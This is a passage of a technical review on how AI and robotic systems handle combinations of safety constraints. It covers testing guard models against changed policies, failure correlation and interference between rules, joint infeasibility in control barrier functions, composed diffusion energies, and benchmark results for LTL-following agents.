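An earlier step in the same study made a much bigger difference. Training on the different forms of input, with no custom policies, raised the guard's PolicyGuardBench score from 4.26 to 64.78. Much of the guard's apparent failure to follow new policies was therefore probably due to difficulty reading records of agents' actions. A test of a new policy should use the same form of input as training.

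Guards trained to read policies also tend to do best on their own developers' benchmarks. Feng and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter guard is 89.3 per cent accurate on their own test and 71.8 per cent accurate on DynaBench. DynaGuard-8B, whose developers built DynaBench, scores 64.1 per cent on Feng and colleagues' test and 80.1 per cent on DynaBench. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives scores from an internal test with multiple policies, where GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B gets 46.3 per cent and the general model gpt-5-thinking gets 43.2 per cent. On SafePyramid's L1, the same guard scores 2.0 per cent when given the whole policy, far below every general model tested. Buyers should give little weight to a developer's own benchmark unless its policies resemble theirs.

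### Testing a guard before the rules change

Suppose a housing charity runs a chatbot for tenants, and a guard model checks the chatbot's replies against a policy of 20 rules. One rule forbids legal advice. The charity wants to add an exception that lets the chatbot explain notice periods if it also refers the tenant to an adviser. It also wants to add a rule against asking about immigration status. The exception tests whether the guard can combine rules. The new rule may be a new type of constraint for the guard, depending on its training data.

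The charity first needs conversations in which the policy change affects the correct verdict. It can have the guard judge one reply about notice periods under the old policy, which forbids it, and the new one, which permits it. It can then remove the reply's referral to an adviser, so that the reply breaks the new policy too. Feng and colleagues build training data from both kinds of edit, to the policy and to the reply. The charity should also include conversations that neither edit affects, to check that the guard still applies the other rules. Two people should label every case independently, and the charity should rewrite any rule they disagree on before testing a guard on it.

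Feng and colleagues edit the policy in ways that should not change the verdict. They reorder the rules, rename their labels and add relevant rules that nobody has broken. A guard that changes its verdict after such an edit is reacting to the policy's layout. Adding unbroken rules also shows how much the policy's length alone affects the verdict, a comparison that SafePyramid lacks.

The charity then runs the same conversations with different amounts of the policy. The results for the notice-period exception might look like this:

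| What the guard receives | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The legal-advice rule and its exception | 94% |
| The full new policy | 71% |
| The full new policy, with the rules reordered | 58% |

This guard can interpret the exception correctly but often fails to apply it within the full policy, and its results depend on the order of the rules. The charity could have the guard judge each rule separately, together with its exceptions, or use a system that first selects the relevant rules. If the first row had been low as well, the charity would need to define its terms more clearly or train the guard on examples. After any training, it should repeat the whole test, because the image guard trained on policy 4 became worse at applying policy 5.

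For each changed rule, the charity should count missed violations, false alarms and refusals separately, and check how many cases the guard leaves to staff. Pham and colleagues had their guard decide a case only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they set so that it would decide at least 80 per cent of familiar cases. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version without training to make its confidence reliable decided only 34 to 42 per cent of cases. The version with that training decided 73 to 78 per cent, though it made more mistakes on the cases it decided. If the charity's guard behaved like the first version, staff who expected to review a fifth of all conversations would have to review around three fifths.

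## Why constraints met one at a time can fail together

The table-clearing robot may obey the mug rule and the laptop rule when each applies alone, but break one of them when both apply. This failure has four possible causes, each with a different remedy.

| Cause | Example at the table | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated errors | The robot occasionally breaks each rule, so two rules give it more chances to fail | Fewer errors on each rule |
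| Interference | Steering round the mug makes the robot more likely to pass over the laptop, although a safe route exists | Practice with combinations |
| Joint infeasibility | The robot has moved to a spot from which it can't avoid both objects | Acting earlier |
| Rules that change one another | The owner adds that the robot should catch a mug that is about to fall | Specifying the correct behaviour for the combination |

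### Accumulated errors

Suppose the robot meets each of seven constraints in 90 per cent of trials, and its failures are independent. As with a guard model's exact-set score, the separate rates multiply, so the robot meets all seven in about 48 per cent of trials ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$). To meet all seven in 90 per cent of trials, it would have to meet each one in about 98.5 per cent.

Failures may not be independent. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) gives limits that hold in any case. If $p_i$ is the rate for constraint $i$, then

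$$\max\Big\{0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Big\} \;\le\; P(\text{all met}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i .$$

If a robot meets each of seven constraints in 90 per cent of trials, it may meet all seven together in anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent of trials. The rate is 30 per cent if no two failures ever occur in the same trial, and 90 per cent if all seven constraints fail in the same trials. The range shrinks as the constraints become more reliable. At 98.6 per cent each, the robot is certain to meet all seven in at least 90 per cent of trials, which is only slightly below the rate if failures were independent.

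*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether failures were independent in pairs of language model agents, where one agent hands its work to the other. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90 per cent of the missions in which at least one failed. The same arithmetic applies to constraints, although the study measured failures of agents. Overlapping failures raise the chance that everything succeeds, but they also make a backup less useful. A developer who adds a second safety filter built on the same model may therefore get much less protection than if the two filters failed independently.

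Bhardwaj and colleagues also narrow the range by measuring how often components succeed together. For a four-stage pipeline, increasing the measurements from ten to fourteen raised the guaranteed success rate from 25 to 41 per cent.

Repeated attempts at the same prompt can also fail together. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. This raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54.

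### Interference between constraints

Interference is the difference between the observed joint rate and the product of the separate rates:

$$I = P(\text{all met}) - \prod_i p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the rate at which the system meets constraint $i$ when no other constraint applies. A negative value means that the combination does worse than accumulated errors predict. If the robot meets the mug rule and the laptop rule in 90 per cent of trials each, the product is 81 per cent. If it meets both in only 74 per cent, interference is −7 points.

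To keep the scenes matched, the designer leaves both objects on the table throughout and changes only which rules apply.

A small value of $I$ can hide two larger effects that offset each other. Let $r_i$ be the rate at which the robot meets constraint $i$ while the others also apply. Then

$$I = \underbrace{\prod_i r_i - \prod_i p_i}_{\text{change in separate rates}} + \underbrace{P(\text{all met}) - \prod_i r_i}_{\text{overlap of failures}} .$$

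Suppose each rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent when both rules apply. The product of the two rates then falls 17 points, from 81 to 64 per cent. The observed 74 per cent is 10 points higher than 64 because the failures tend to occur in the same trials. $I$ is therefore only −7, although the robot has become considerably worse at each rule.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed one to three IFBench constraints in conversations and tested 14 language models on the final reply. The models met every constraint in 33.4 per cent of tasks with one constraint, 20.5 per cent with two and 12.5 per cent with three. Every model met all the constraints more often than it would have if failures were independent, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. The researchers think failures overlap because some tasks make every constraint in them hard to meet.

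Xu and colleagues' figures are close to what the formula for overlap gives. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, met 46.9 per cent of the constraints in two-constraint tasks. Multiplying that rate by itself gives 22.0 per cent, and the model passed 27.6 per cent of those tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether adding a constraint makes the others harder to meet. The average rate per constraint rose from 33.4 per cent alone to 40.1 per cent in pairs, but Xu and colleagues kept only tasks in which a strong model had met every constraint at least once in eight attempts, which probably removed many of the hardest pairs.

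In Vasileva's results, each constraint was met less often on average as prompts included more of them. With $k$ constraints, from one to twelve, the average rate was about $72.0 \times 0.922^{k-1}$ per cent. It fell to about 41 per cent with eight, although the constraints in longer lists were no harder on their own. Failures in the same reply were only weakly correlated, at 0.067 on average. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences is likely to fail both a sentence count and an acrostic.

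Vasileva concludes that the collapse comes from accumulation, not from interference between particular pairs. The weak correlations support the claim about pairs. But each constraint became harder to meet as others were added to the prompt, and under the definition above that is also interference, across the whole list rather than within pairs. Vasileva's comparison with a product of rates can't show how large this interference is, because it gives a difference of 26 points even for a single constraint, where the joint and separate rates are the same thing. This is apparently because the baseline rates are averages over prompts of every length.

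Averaging over different systems also distorts the measure of interference. Vasileva's 15 models met all eight constraints in 5.7 per cent of prompts, while their average rate for a single constraint, raised to the eighth power ($0.41^8$), is below 0.1 per cent. Much of that gap probably arises because the average mixes strong and weak models. If one model meets each of two constraints 90 per cent of the time and another meets each 10 per cent of the time, their average rate is 50 per cent, which squared gives 25 per cent. But if failures are independent, the two models meet both constraints 81 per cent and 1 per cent of the time, an average of 41 per cent. The designer should therefore calculate interference for each system separately.

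### Joint infeasibility

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 20 metres ahead. Stopping from speed $v$ within distance $d$ takes a deceleration of $v^2/2d$, here 10 m/s², which is the most the brakes can deliver. Another car is following so closely that it will hit the first car if the first car brakes at more than 6 m/s². The driver can avoid the obstacle by braking hard, or the car behind by braking gently, but not both. At 6 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s.

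Stopping from 20 m/s at a deceleration of 6 m/s² takes $20^2/(2 \times 6) = 33.3$ metres, so a controller that plans for both constraints must start braking at least that far away.

| Distance when braking starts | Braking needed | Can avoid the obstacle? | Can avoid the car behind? | Can avoid both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m/s² | yes, just | yes | no |
| 25 m | 8 m/s² | yes | yes | no |
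| 33.3 m | 6 m/s² | yes | yes | yes, just |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | yes | yes | yes |

The value function from the first section makes this general. Let $m_i(s,\pi)$ be the smallest margin to failure set $i$ that occurs when the system starts in state $s$ and follows control policy $\pi$. The separate and joint safety values are

$$V_i(s) = \max_\pi m_i(s,\pi), \qquad V_{\text{joint}}(s) = \max_\pi \min_i m_i(s,\pi).$$

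Under any control policy, the smallest of the margins is no larger than the margin for a particular constraint $j$. The best achievable smallest margin is therefore no larger than the best achievable margin for $j$, which is $V_j(s)$. Since this is true for every $j$,

$$V_{\text{joint}}(s) \le \min_j V_j(s).$$

The two sides are equal only if a single control policy can keep every margin at or above the right-hand side. In the driving example, no policy can do this at 25 metres, so the joint value is lower.

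The largest safe set for all the constraints together, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls the viability kernel, therefore lies inside the overlap of the largest safe sets for the individual constraints, and it can be much smaller than that overlap.

This limits what a developer can do with separately learned safety filters. Suppose one filter handles obstacles and another handles cars behind, and the car proceeds whenever both filters' values are non-negative. At 25 metres both values are positive, but a collision is already unavoidable. Running the filters one after the other doesn't help, because the first replaces the proposed action with hard braking and the second replaces that with gentle braking. More training won't help either, because the combination fails even when both filters are perfect.

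If the learned values are accurate, a negative value from either filter proves that the state is unsafe, but two positive values don't prove that it is safe. To prove safety, the developer has to solve the joint problem by taking the smaller of the margins $h_1$ and $h_2$ in each state and computing one value function from the result, instead of computing $V_1$ and $V_2$ separately and taking the smaller.

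### Combining control barrier functions

A control policy that always maximises the safety value never lets the system move closer to danger. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) describes this as often too restrictive for a safety filter. Many filters use a control barrier function instead. This is a function $h$ that is non-negative in the safe set and for which, in every state $x$, some input $u$ satisfies

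$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The margin may shrink, but only slowly once it is small. With several constraints, the filter looks for the input that satisfies every condition and is closest to the proposed one. Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025) stress in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* that the developer must check separately whether such an input exists, even when each function is valid on its own.

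Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, give an exact test of whether constraints can be met together. In the driving example at 20 metres, braking $b$ has to satisfy $b - 10 \ge 0$ and $6 - b \ge 0$. Adding the two cancels $b$ and leaves $-4 \ge 0$, which is false, so no level of braking works. In general, the developer multiplies each condition by a non-negative weight and adds the results. If every choice of weights that cancels the input leaves a remainder that is not negative, in every state, the filter can always find an input. Molnar and Ames assume unlimited inputs, but a developer can include input limits as further conditions of the same form.

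They also merge $N$ functions into one smooth function,

$$h(x) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\kappa h_i(x)},$$

which is never above the smallest $h_i$ and at most $(\ln N)/\kappa$ below it. Every state that the merged function marks as safe therefore meets all the constraints at that moment. Merging doesn't guarantee that the system can stay there, so the developer still has to check that the result is a control barrier function.

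The conflict can be harder to spot when steering is involved. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) describes a vehicle heading into the corner between two walls. The vehicle can avoid either wall by braking and steering away from it, but this turns it towards the other wall. If the walls meet at a right angle, each barrier function relies on twice the acceleration away from its wall that the vehicle can achieve away from both walls at once.

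Breeden and Panagou design each function as if the vehicle had weaker controls. Suppose the vehicle can accelerate by at most 1 m/s² in any direction, and each of two functions relies on at most 0.7 m/s². Two corrections at right angles then combine to at most 0.99 m/s², which is within the limit. The method requires the functions to be "non-interfering", meaning that the input directions that improve any two of them are at most 90 degrees apart. The functions for the obstacle and the following car fail this requirement, because braking harder to avoid the obstacle brings the following car closer. For such cases, Breeden and Panagou use an algorithm that finds states where the conditions conflict and removes them from the safe set. At 20 m/s with a car close behind, it would remove all states where the obstacle is less than 33.3 metres away.

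Some combinations of constraints are easier to handle. Ong and colleagues point to earlier proofs that cover safe sets with parallel boundaries and constraints that keep each quantity within a fixed range. Constraints on separate robots are also easier to combine, because each robot has its own controls. All these methods depend on equations of motion. According to Breeden and Panagou, developers who learn barrier functions from data can get a probabilistic guarantee at best.

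### Rules that change one another

In the examples so far, each rule means the same thing in a combination as it does alone. Exceptions and priorities can change that meaning. If the owner adds that the robot should catch a mug that is about to fall, touching the mug becomes correct where the original rule forbade it. A robot that obeyed the original rule perfectly could then fail every trial with a falling mug. The product rule gives no useful prediction here because the separate tests and the joint test have different correct answers. SafePyramid's exceptions and conditional rules create the same problem for guard models.

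When two rules conflict and no priority is stated, which one a system breaks depends on its own tendencies. Vasileva's tests included 444 prompts that no reply could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". In this kind of conflict, the models included the required words in 73 per cent of cases and never avoided the banned letter. When a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement for numbers that add up to a given total, they obeyed the ban in 91 per cent of cases and never met the requirement. All 15 models leaned the same way. *ConInstruct* (2025) also finds that models satisfy a constraint significantly less often when a conflicting one is added.

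A developer can't assume that a safety rule will override a later instruction just because the model obeys the rule when it is given alone. Before testing combinations of rules, the developer should write down which rule has priority and the correct action for each combination. Otherwise, a violation could mean either that the model misread the rules or that the rules had no agreed meaning.

### When a learner can handle an unseen combination

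Even if a correct action exists and the rules are clear, the learner may never have practised the combination. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove that a model can handle new combinations under certain conditions. Their example is a program that draws two shapes, one partly covering the other, from a list of positions, sizes and colours. A model that reproduces the training images exactly will also draw new combinations correctly if:

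- the rule for combining the parts is known and built into the model;
- every setting of each part appears somewhere in training;
- training varies the other part enough to reveal each part's full effect, so that every pixel of the shape behind is visible at least once.

The proof also needs some technical assumptions about smoothness and a known starting point.

In one experiment, Wiedemer and colleagues trained on images in which one shape varied freely while the other stayed in one of a few basic configurations. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average image. A model with the overlay rule built in scored 0.957 on familiar combinations and 0.951 across all combinations. An ordinary network of similar size scored 0.948 on familiar combinations but −0.500 across all combinations. When they left a range of positions out of training,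 even the model with the built-in rule made errors in exactly that range. The conditions are sufficient, but they are not necessary, because another version violated the third and still scored 0.979.

Redhardt and colleagues found that large ordinary networks can do without built-in structure when training covers the modules well. The number of training tasks these networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations. The researchers also proved that a network can approximate every combination of $M$ modules to within an error $\epsilon$ using on the order of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon} + M$ neurons, whereas memorising each combination would take exponentially more capacity. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a network.

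The ordinary network in the drawing experiment probably failed because it had seen only a small fraction of the possible pairs. Redhardt and colleagues trained their networks on much more varied combinations. They found the same pattern in a grid world where an agent had to act well under new combinations of rewards. That task is closer to the table-clearing robot's, although an agent can usually give up some of one reward to get more of another, and it can't make that trade with constraints.

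In networks that handled new combinations, Redhardt and colleagues could recover the list of active modules from the network's internal activity with a linear decoder. In networks that failed, much of this information was missing from the deeper layers, even when the input had listed the modules. A developer could use the same method to check whether the robot's network still represents the laptop rule once the mug rule also applies. The evidence is a correlation, so finding both rules in the network wouldn't prove that the robot can follow them together.

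For safety constraints, the theory is most encouraging about recognising violations. If no rule modifies another, a state is forbidden whenever at least one constraint forbids it, so a system that recognises each violation separately can recognise violations of any combination. Choosing actions is harder, because the separate safety values give only an upper limit on the joint value. A driving agent could practise stopping for obstacles with no cars behind it, and keeping its distance from following cars with no obstacles ahead. It would then have encountered both constraints many times, but its training would have given it no reason to start braking at 33.3 metres.

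## Testing new combinations on robots and reinforcement learning agents

An agent that has practised two constraints separately may not be able to handle both at once. To address this, developers have tried learning a model for each type of constraint and adding the models together, training one control policy on many combinations, and splitting a combined requirement into steps that the agent has already practised. All three approaches aim for broader generalization than CORMA's tests on unseen sets of budgets, which changed only the limits on constraints that the robots had trained on together.

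### Adding one model per constraint type

The HazardWorld agent handled several constraints at once by adding up its maps of forbidden cells. A different group, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2023), applied a similar idea in *Compositional Diffusion-Based Continuous Constraint Solvers* to choices with a continuous range, such as where to put a bowl. Their system, Diffusion-CCSP, represents each problem as a constraint graph. Some nodes stand for quantities the robot must choose, such as each object's final position, and others stand for constraints, each linked to the quantities it restricts. If bowl A has to go into a box, next to bowl B but not overlapping it, the graph contains the constraints "in", "close to" and "collision-free". A new combination is represented by a new graph built from the same types of constraint.

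Each type has its own denoising model. In training, the researchers take a valid arrangement, shift the objects by random amounts and have the models jointly predict the shifts. To solve a new problem, the system starts from random positions and repeatedly moves the objects to undo the predicted shifts, combining the predictions of every constraint in the graph. It also adds a small random move at each step, a technique called Langevin sampling. Each model in effect defines an energy $E_c$, a number that is low where constraint $c$ holds, and the system looks for the arrangement $x$ with the lowest total:

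$$x^{*} = \arg\min_x \sum_c E_c(x).$$

Diffusion-CCSP was trained on problems with two to four objects for packing triangles or arranging rectangles, and three to five for packing household items into a box with a simulated arm. The tests included larger problems, such as a rectangle problem with six objects and 45 constraints of 13 types. Within ten attempts, Diffusion-CCSP found valid arrangements for 60 to 80 per cent of packing problems with six objects. A simpler method, which placed objects at random and rejected bad placements, solved hardly any of the six-object rectangle problems.

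If all the packing problems were equally hard, those rates would mean a single attempt succeeds only about 9 to 15 per cent of the time. Ten attempts help because a simulator or a geometric check can pick out a valid one. Without such a check, the robot would have to act on an arrangement that is probably wrong.

These tests changed the number of objects and constraints but did not hold out any pair of types, so they show that the models can handle larger problems but not whether they can handle two types that never occurred together in training. On the triangles, a single network called StructDiffusion did about as well as the method overall and generalized better to larger problems. But StructDiffusion accepts only one overall constraint, so it couldn't be used on the rectangles.

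In 4,000 attempts at rectangle problems with two to four objects, the constraints that failed most often were those satisfied only in a small area, such as vertical alignment. These constraints also tended to have the fewest training examples, so either the small area or the shortage of examples could be the cause. A designer should report which constraint failed in each combination, because one weak model can account for most of the joint failures.

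Diffusion-CCSP generates the final positions of objects, and a motion planner then checks whether the arm can move them there. The results therefore don't show whether a moving robot would act early enough to satisfy two constraints, as the driving agent must.

### When adding energies gives the right answer

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, set out the conditions under which separately learned energies add up correctly. Du had also worked on Diffusion-CCSP. For constraints $c_1$ to $c_n$, the correct total is

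$$E(x \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) = E(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(E(x \mid c_i) - E(x)\big),$$

where $E(x)$ reflects how common arrangement $x$ is before any constraint applies. Each constraint's model already includes this information, so simply adding $n$ models counts it $n$ times. Suppose cups stand in the middle of the table three times as often as at the edge. Adding four models without the correction makes the middle $3^4 = 81$ times as likely as the edge, even if the constraints favour neither. Diffusion-CCSP makes no such correction, but its equations treat all valid arrangements as equally likely, in which case it needs none.

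The formula assumes that the constraints are independent given the arrangement. This is true when the finished arrangement determines whether each constraint holds, as with most rules about distance or position. It is harder to ensure that each model is accurate for the arrangements that satisfy all the constraints together. A model of the mug rule may have few training examples in the narrow gap between a mug and a laptop, but the robot may have to use that gap once both rules apply.

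Combining denoising models adds another source of error. When an arrangement is half-finished, each constraint may still end up met or broken, and the two outcomes may depend on each other. The sum of the models' predictions is therefore only approximate. According to Dai and Du, Langevin sampling on the summed energies is one way to correct this. Diffusion-CCSP already used such sampling in 2023 and performed better than a version without it.

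The approximation can work even for constraints that rarely hold together. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) combines two constraints on small images, one on red pixels and one on colour saturation. Each holds for about a quarter of the training images, but both hold for only 1.28 per cent, compared with 6.69 per cent if they were independent. Adding the guidance from two separately trained models raised the share of generated images that met both constraints from 0.5 to 83.4 per cent. The test covered only this pair of constraints and did not involve robots.

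Separately trained energies also have no common scale, so the developer has to choose a weight for each one. Yang and colleagues gave every constraint in Diffusion-CCSP the same weight. They suggest that this worked partly because they had trained the models together on problems with several constraints. A developer who adds a new safety model to older ones loses that advantage. If the new model's energies are too small, the search may break the new rule to satisfy the others slightly better.

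The search for the lowest total can fail too. If no arrangement satisfies every constraint (joint infeasibility), the system still returns an answer. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) demonstrates this by combining two energies with different low points, which produces samples that form a ring of compromises between them. Even when a solution exists, a sum of energies can have false low points where the search gets stuck. *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this with energies that stay bowl-shaped when added. That shape suits a limit on carrying height but not a rule to stay away from a mug, because the permitted positions surround the forbidden ones.

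In *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found an error in planners that join short stretches of movement into a long route. Each stretch depends on its end points, and neighbouring stretches overlap. Earlier planners averaged the predictions in the overlap or let one overwrite the other. Both methods ignore how the middle of a stretch would change if its end points moved, and the researchers prove that the resulting updates generally don't minimise any single energy. Adding the missing term for this effect raised success in the largest mazes from 77 to 84 per cent for a point robot and from 72 to 82 per cent for a four-legged one, although the four-legged robot's results varied by several points between runs. These planners combine stretches of time, not types of constraint, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to safety rules.

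### Training one control policy on many combinations

*Vision-Language Guided Safe Dynamic Manipulation via Object-Centric Transformers* (Saxena, Kroemer and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a system called VLTSafe. The system must quickly pull a cereal box from under another box on a cluttered table and put it in a goal area, without letting the top box move too far. Every other object has one of four labels: no contact, gentle contact only, any contact, or do not move over.

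The control policy is a transformer, a network that processes a list of items called tokens. Each token represents one object and contains its position, velocity and constraint label, along with the goal. The list can be any length, so the network accepts scenes with more objects than it trained on. A mask directs each object's token mainly to the robot's hand and the three nearest objects, since distant objects rarely matter at any moment. In use, GPT-4o chooses the labels from a photograph and a description of the task.

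Training uses a reach-avoid objective, which gives credit only if the robot finishes the task without breaking a constraint on the way:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\max_{t \ge 0}\,\min\Big\{\ell(s_t),\; \min_{\tau \le t} g(s_\tau)\Big\}, \qquad g(s) = \min_i g_i(s).$$

Here $\ell$ is non-negative once the task is complete, and $g_i$ is the margin to failure set $i$. Because $g$ is the smallest of these margins, training estimates the joint value directly, which was necessary in the driving example.

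Saxena and colleagues trained and tested three networks of similar size on scenes with six objects. The table shows how often each finished the task safely.

| Network | Every object labelled "no contact" (%) | Random labels in each episode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82 | 40.5 |
| Transformer without the mask | 85.5 | 60.3 |
| VLTSafe | 95.5 | 78.5 |

Every network did worse when the constraints were mixed, but VLTSafe lost 17 points, compared with 41.5 for the ordinary network. The labels were chosen at random instead of by GPT-4o, so the scores measure how well the networks complied with a given label, not whether the right label could be recognized.

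Training and testing used the same random process, so the 78.5 per cent does not measure performance on new combinations. There are 4,096 ways to give six objects one of four labels each, so the exact set of labels may often have been new, but training would have included every pair of labels many times.

A second control policy provides a better test. Saxena and colleagues trained it with a fixed label for each object, and it finished safely in 79.5 per cent of scenes that kept those labels. With random labels, its success rate fell by 12.5 per cent, which probably means percentage points and a new rate of 67.0 per cent, or 69.6 per cent if the fall was relative. The policy trained on random labels succeeded in 78.5 per cent of the same scenes. Measured against that ceiling, the unfamiliar labels lowered the success rate by about 9 to 11.5 percentage points.

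Some of that gap may come from individual objects getting new labels rather than from new combinations of labels. An object always labeled "no contact" in training could be labeled "any contact" in the test. A cleaner split would vary every object's label in training but never put two chosen labels, such as "no contact" and "do not move over", in the same scene.

Saxena and colleagues also tested both control policies with eight and ten objects. Training on random labels still helped, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of objects grew. They treat these scenes as new combinations because extra objects add constraints. But the scenes are also more crowded, and crowding alone can lower success considerably. When every object had the same "no contact" label, doubling the number from six to twelve reduced VLTSafe's success by 29 per cent, and by 60.5 per cent without the mask. The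 tests with eight and ten objects therefore can't show how much of the decline comes from new combinations.

### Splitting a formal specification into steps

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements that apply over time. It starts from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each moment. It joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). The owner of the table-clearing robot could write

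$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{mug} \;\wedge\; (\neg\text{laptop}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{tray}),$$

which means "never touch a mug, and do not pass over the laptop until the glass of water is on the tray". A few propositions are enough to write an unlimited number of formulas, each with an exact meaning. Testers can therefore create as many new combinations as they need, and software can check whether the robot satisfied them.

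*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, an agent that follows formulas it wasn't trained on. GenZ-LTL converts each formula into a Büchi automaton, a graph that records the robot's progress. At each point in the graph, some events bring the robot closer to satisfying the formula and others make that impossible. Together, these events define a subgoal, which consists of something to reach and a set of things to avoid on the way. In the example, the robot first has to get the glass to the tray while avoiding the mugs and the space above the laptop. After that, it only has to avoid the mugs.

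GenZ-LTL trains on one random subgoal at a time and never on a whole formula. It treats avoidance as a hard constraint and learns a value function, like the one in the first section, to estimate whether it can still stay safe. At test time, the agent picks the subgoal with the best balance of expected progress and safety. If it can't reach that subgoal within a time limit, it tries another.

A further step, converting the sensor readings, reduces what the control policy has to learn. Suppose a robot has a separate distance sensor for each colour of region, and the formula requires it to reach blue while avoiding green and yellow. The software passes the blue readings to the policy as "reach" and, in each direction, the smaller of the green and yellow readings as "avoid". The policy never receives the colours, so a formula that forbids green and yellow together, even if new to the user, gives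 it the same kind of input as any other formula. Much of the generalization therefore comes from this conversion, which the researchers programmed, rather than from learning.

The subgoals can still come in a new order, which can cause failures. An agent that plans for one subgoal at a time may finish it in a place from which it can't safely reach the next. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GenZ-LTL can fail for this reason even when the formula is satisfiable. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) instead give the control policy the sequence of upcoming subgoals so that it can account for later ones.

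### Results on unseen formulas

The GenZ-LTL group later built a benchmark for such agents, *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared five methods on formulas like those in training and on unseen ones. In the Zone tasks, a simulated robot has to reach some coloured regions and avoid others. A run counts as a violation if the robot breaks a safety requirement.

| Method | Success, formulas like training (%) | Success, unseen formulas (%) | Violations, formulas like training (%) | Violations, unseen formulas (%) |
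|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58 | 4 | 21 | 40 |
| GCRL-LTL | 85 | 63 | 9 | 11 |
| RAD-embeddings | 92 | 69 | 6 | 15 |
| DeepLTL | 84 | 71 | 9 | 13 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 | 96 | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ in what they give the control policy. LTL2Action encodes the whole remaining formula, RAD-embeddings encodes an automaton, and DeepLTL encodes a sequence of subgoals. GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL both give the policy individual goals, but only GenZ-LTL treats safety as a separate constraint in training.

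The unseen formulas were also longer. Successful runs took about twice as many steps on them, so the robot had about twice as many chances to fail. If its chance of failing at each step stayed the same, the expected success rate would be the square of the rate on familiar formulas. That gives 71 per cent for DeepLTL and 96 per cent for GenZ-LTL, which match the actual results, so length alone could account for the whole drop in both. The other methods did worse than the extra length would explain. RAD-embeddings scored 69 per cent against an expected 85, GCRL-LTL scored 63 against 72, and LTL2Action scored 4 against 34. The calculation is rough because it assumes that failures are spread evenly over a run. The researchers would need unseen formulas of the same length as the training ones to measure the effect of unfamiliarity properly.

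An agent can have a low success rate without a high violation rate, because runs can also fail by running out of time. On unseen formulas, GCRL-LTL broke a safety requirement in 11 per cent of runs and ran out of time in another 26 per cent. LTL2Action ran out of time in 56 per cent, so its violation rate of 40 per cent would probably have been higher with longer runs.

The drop also depends on the task. When a simulated arm had to move its gripper to some regions and avoid others, DeepLTL's success rate fell only from 98 to 95 per cent on unseen formulas, and GenZ-LTL's stayed at 100. On a grid of letters, DeepLTL's success rate fell from 83 to 70 per cent and GenZ-LTL's from 98 to 94.

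Some formulas describe tasks that never end, such as repeatedly visiting two regions without ever entering a third. On these tasks, the methods that don't model safety separately broke the rules much more often. The table gives violation rates in the Zone tasks.

| Task without an end | GCRL-LTL (%) | DeepLTL (%) | GenZ-LTL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one region whenever another has been visited | 44 | 32 | 5 |
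| Keep returning to several regions | 46 | 34 | 4 |
| Reach a region and stay there | 23 | 17 | 4 |

These rates depend on how long each simulation ran. If a robot has a 4 per cent chance of a violation in one run and the risk stays constant, it has a 34 per cent chance in a run ten times as long. A designer who tests a safety rule that must always hold should therefore report violations per hour or per thousand steps as well as per run.

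Guo and colleagues also increased the number of regions the robot had to avoid at once on the letter grid. Violations rose substantially for the methods without a separate safety constraint. GenZ-LTL had the fewest violations, but it completed fewer tasks as the formulas became more complex.

Another test gave two robots a single formula, using control policies trained on one robot. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80 per cent of runs when the robots had separate tasks and 69 per cent when they had to cooperate, compared with 63 and 51 per cent for DeepLTL. A rule that links two robots is a harder combination because one may need to wait for the other. The researchers note that the methods can't satisfy formulas that require communication, and they didn't count collisions between robots.

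### What the robots receive in advance

The LTL methods all rely on a labelling function, which determines the propositions that are true in each state. In SpecRLBench, the simulator supplies the correct labels, but a real robot would have to work them out from its sensors. If the table-clearing robot overlooked a mug in 10 per cent of scenes and then hit it half the time, those errors alone would cause violations in 5 per cent of scenes, even if the robot followed its formula perfectly. That is five times GenZ-LTL's violation rate in the Zone tasks.

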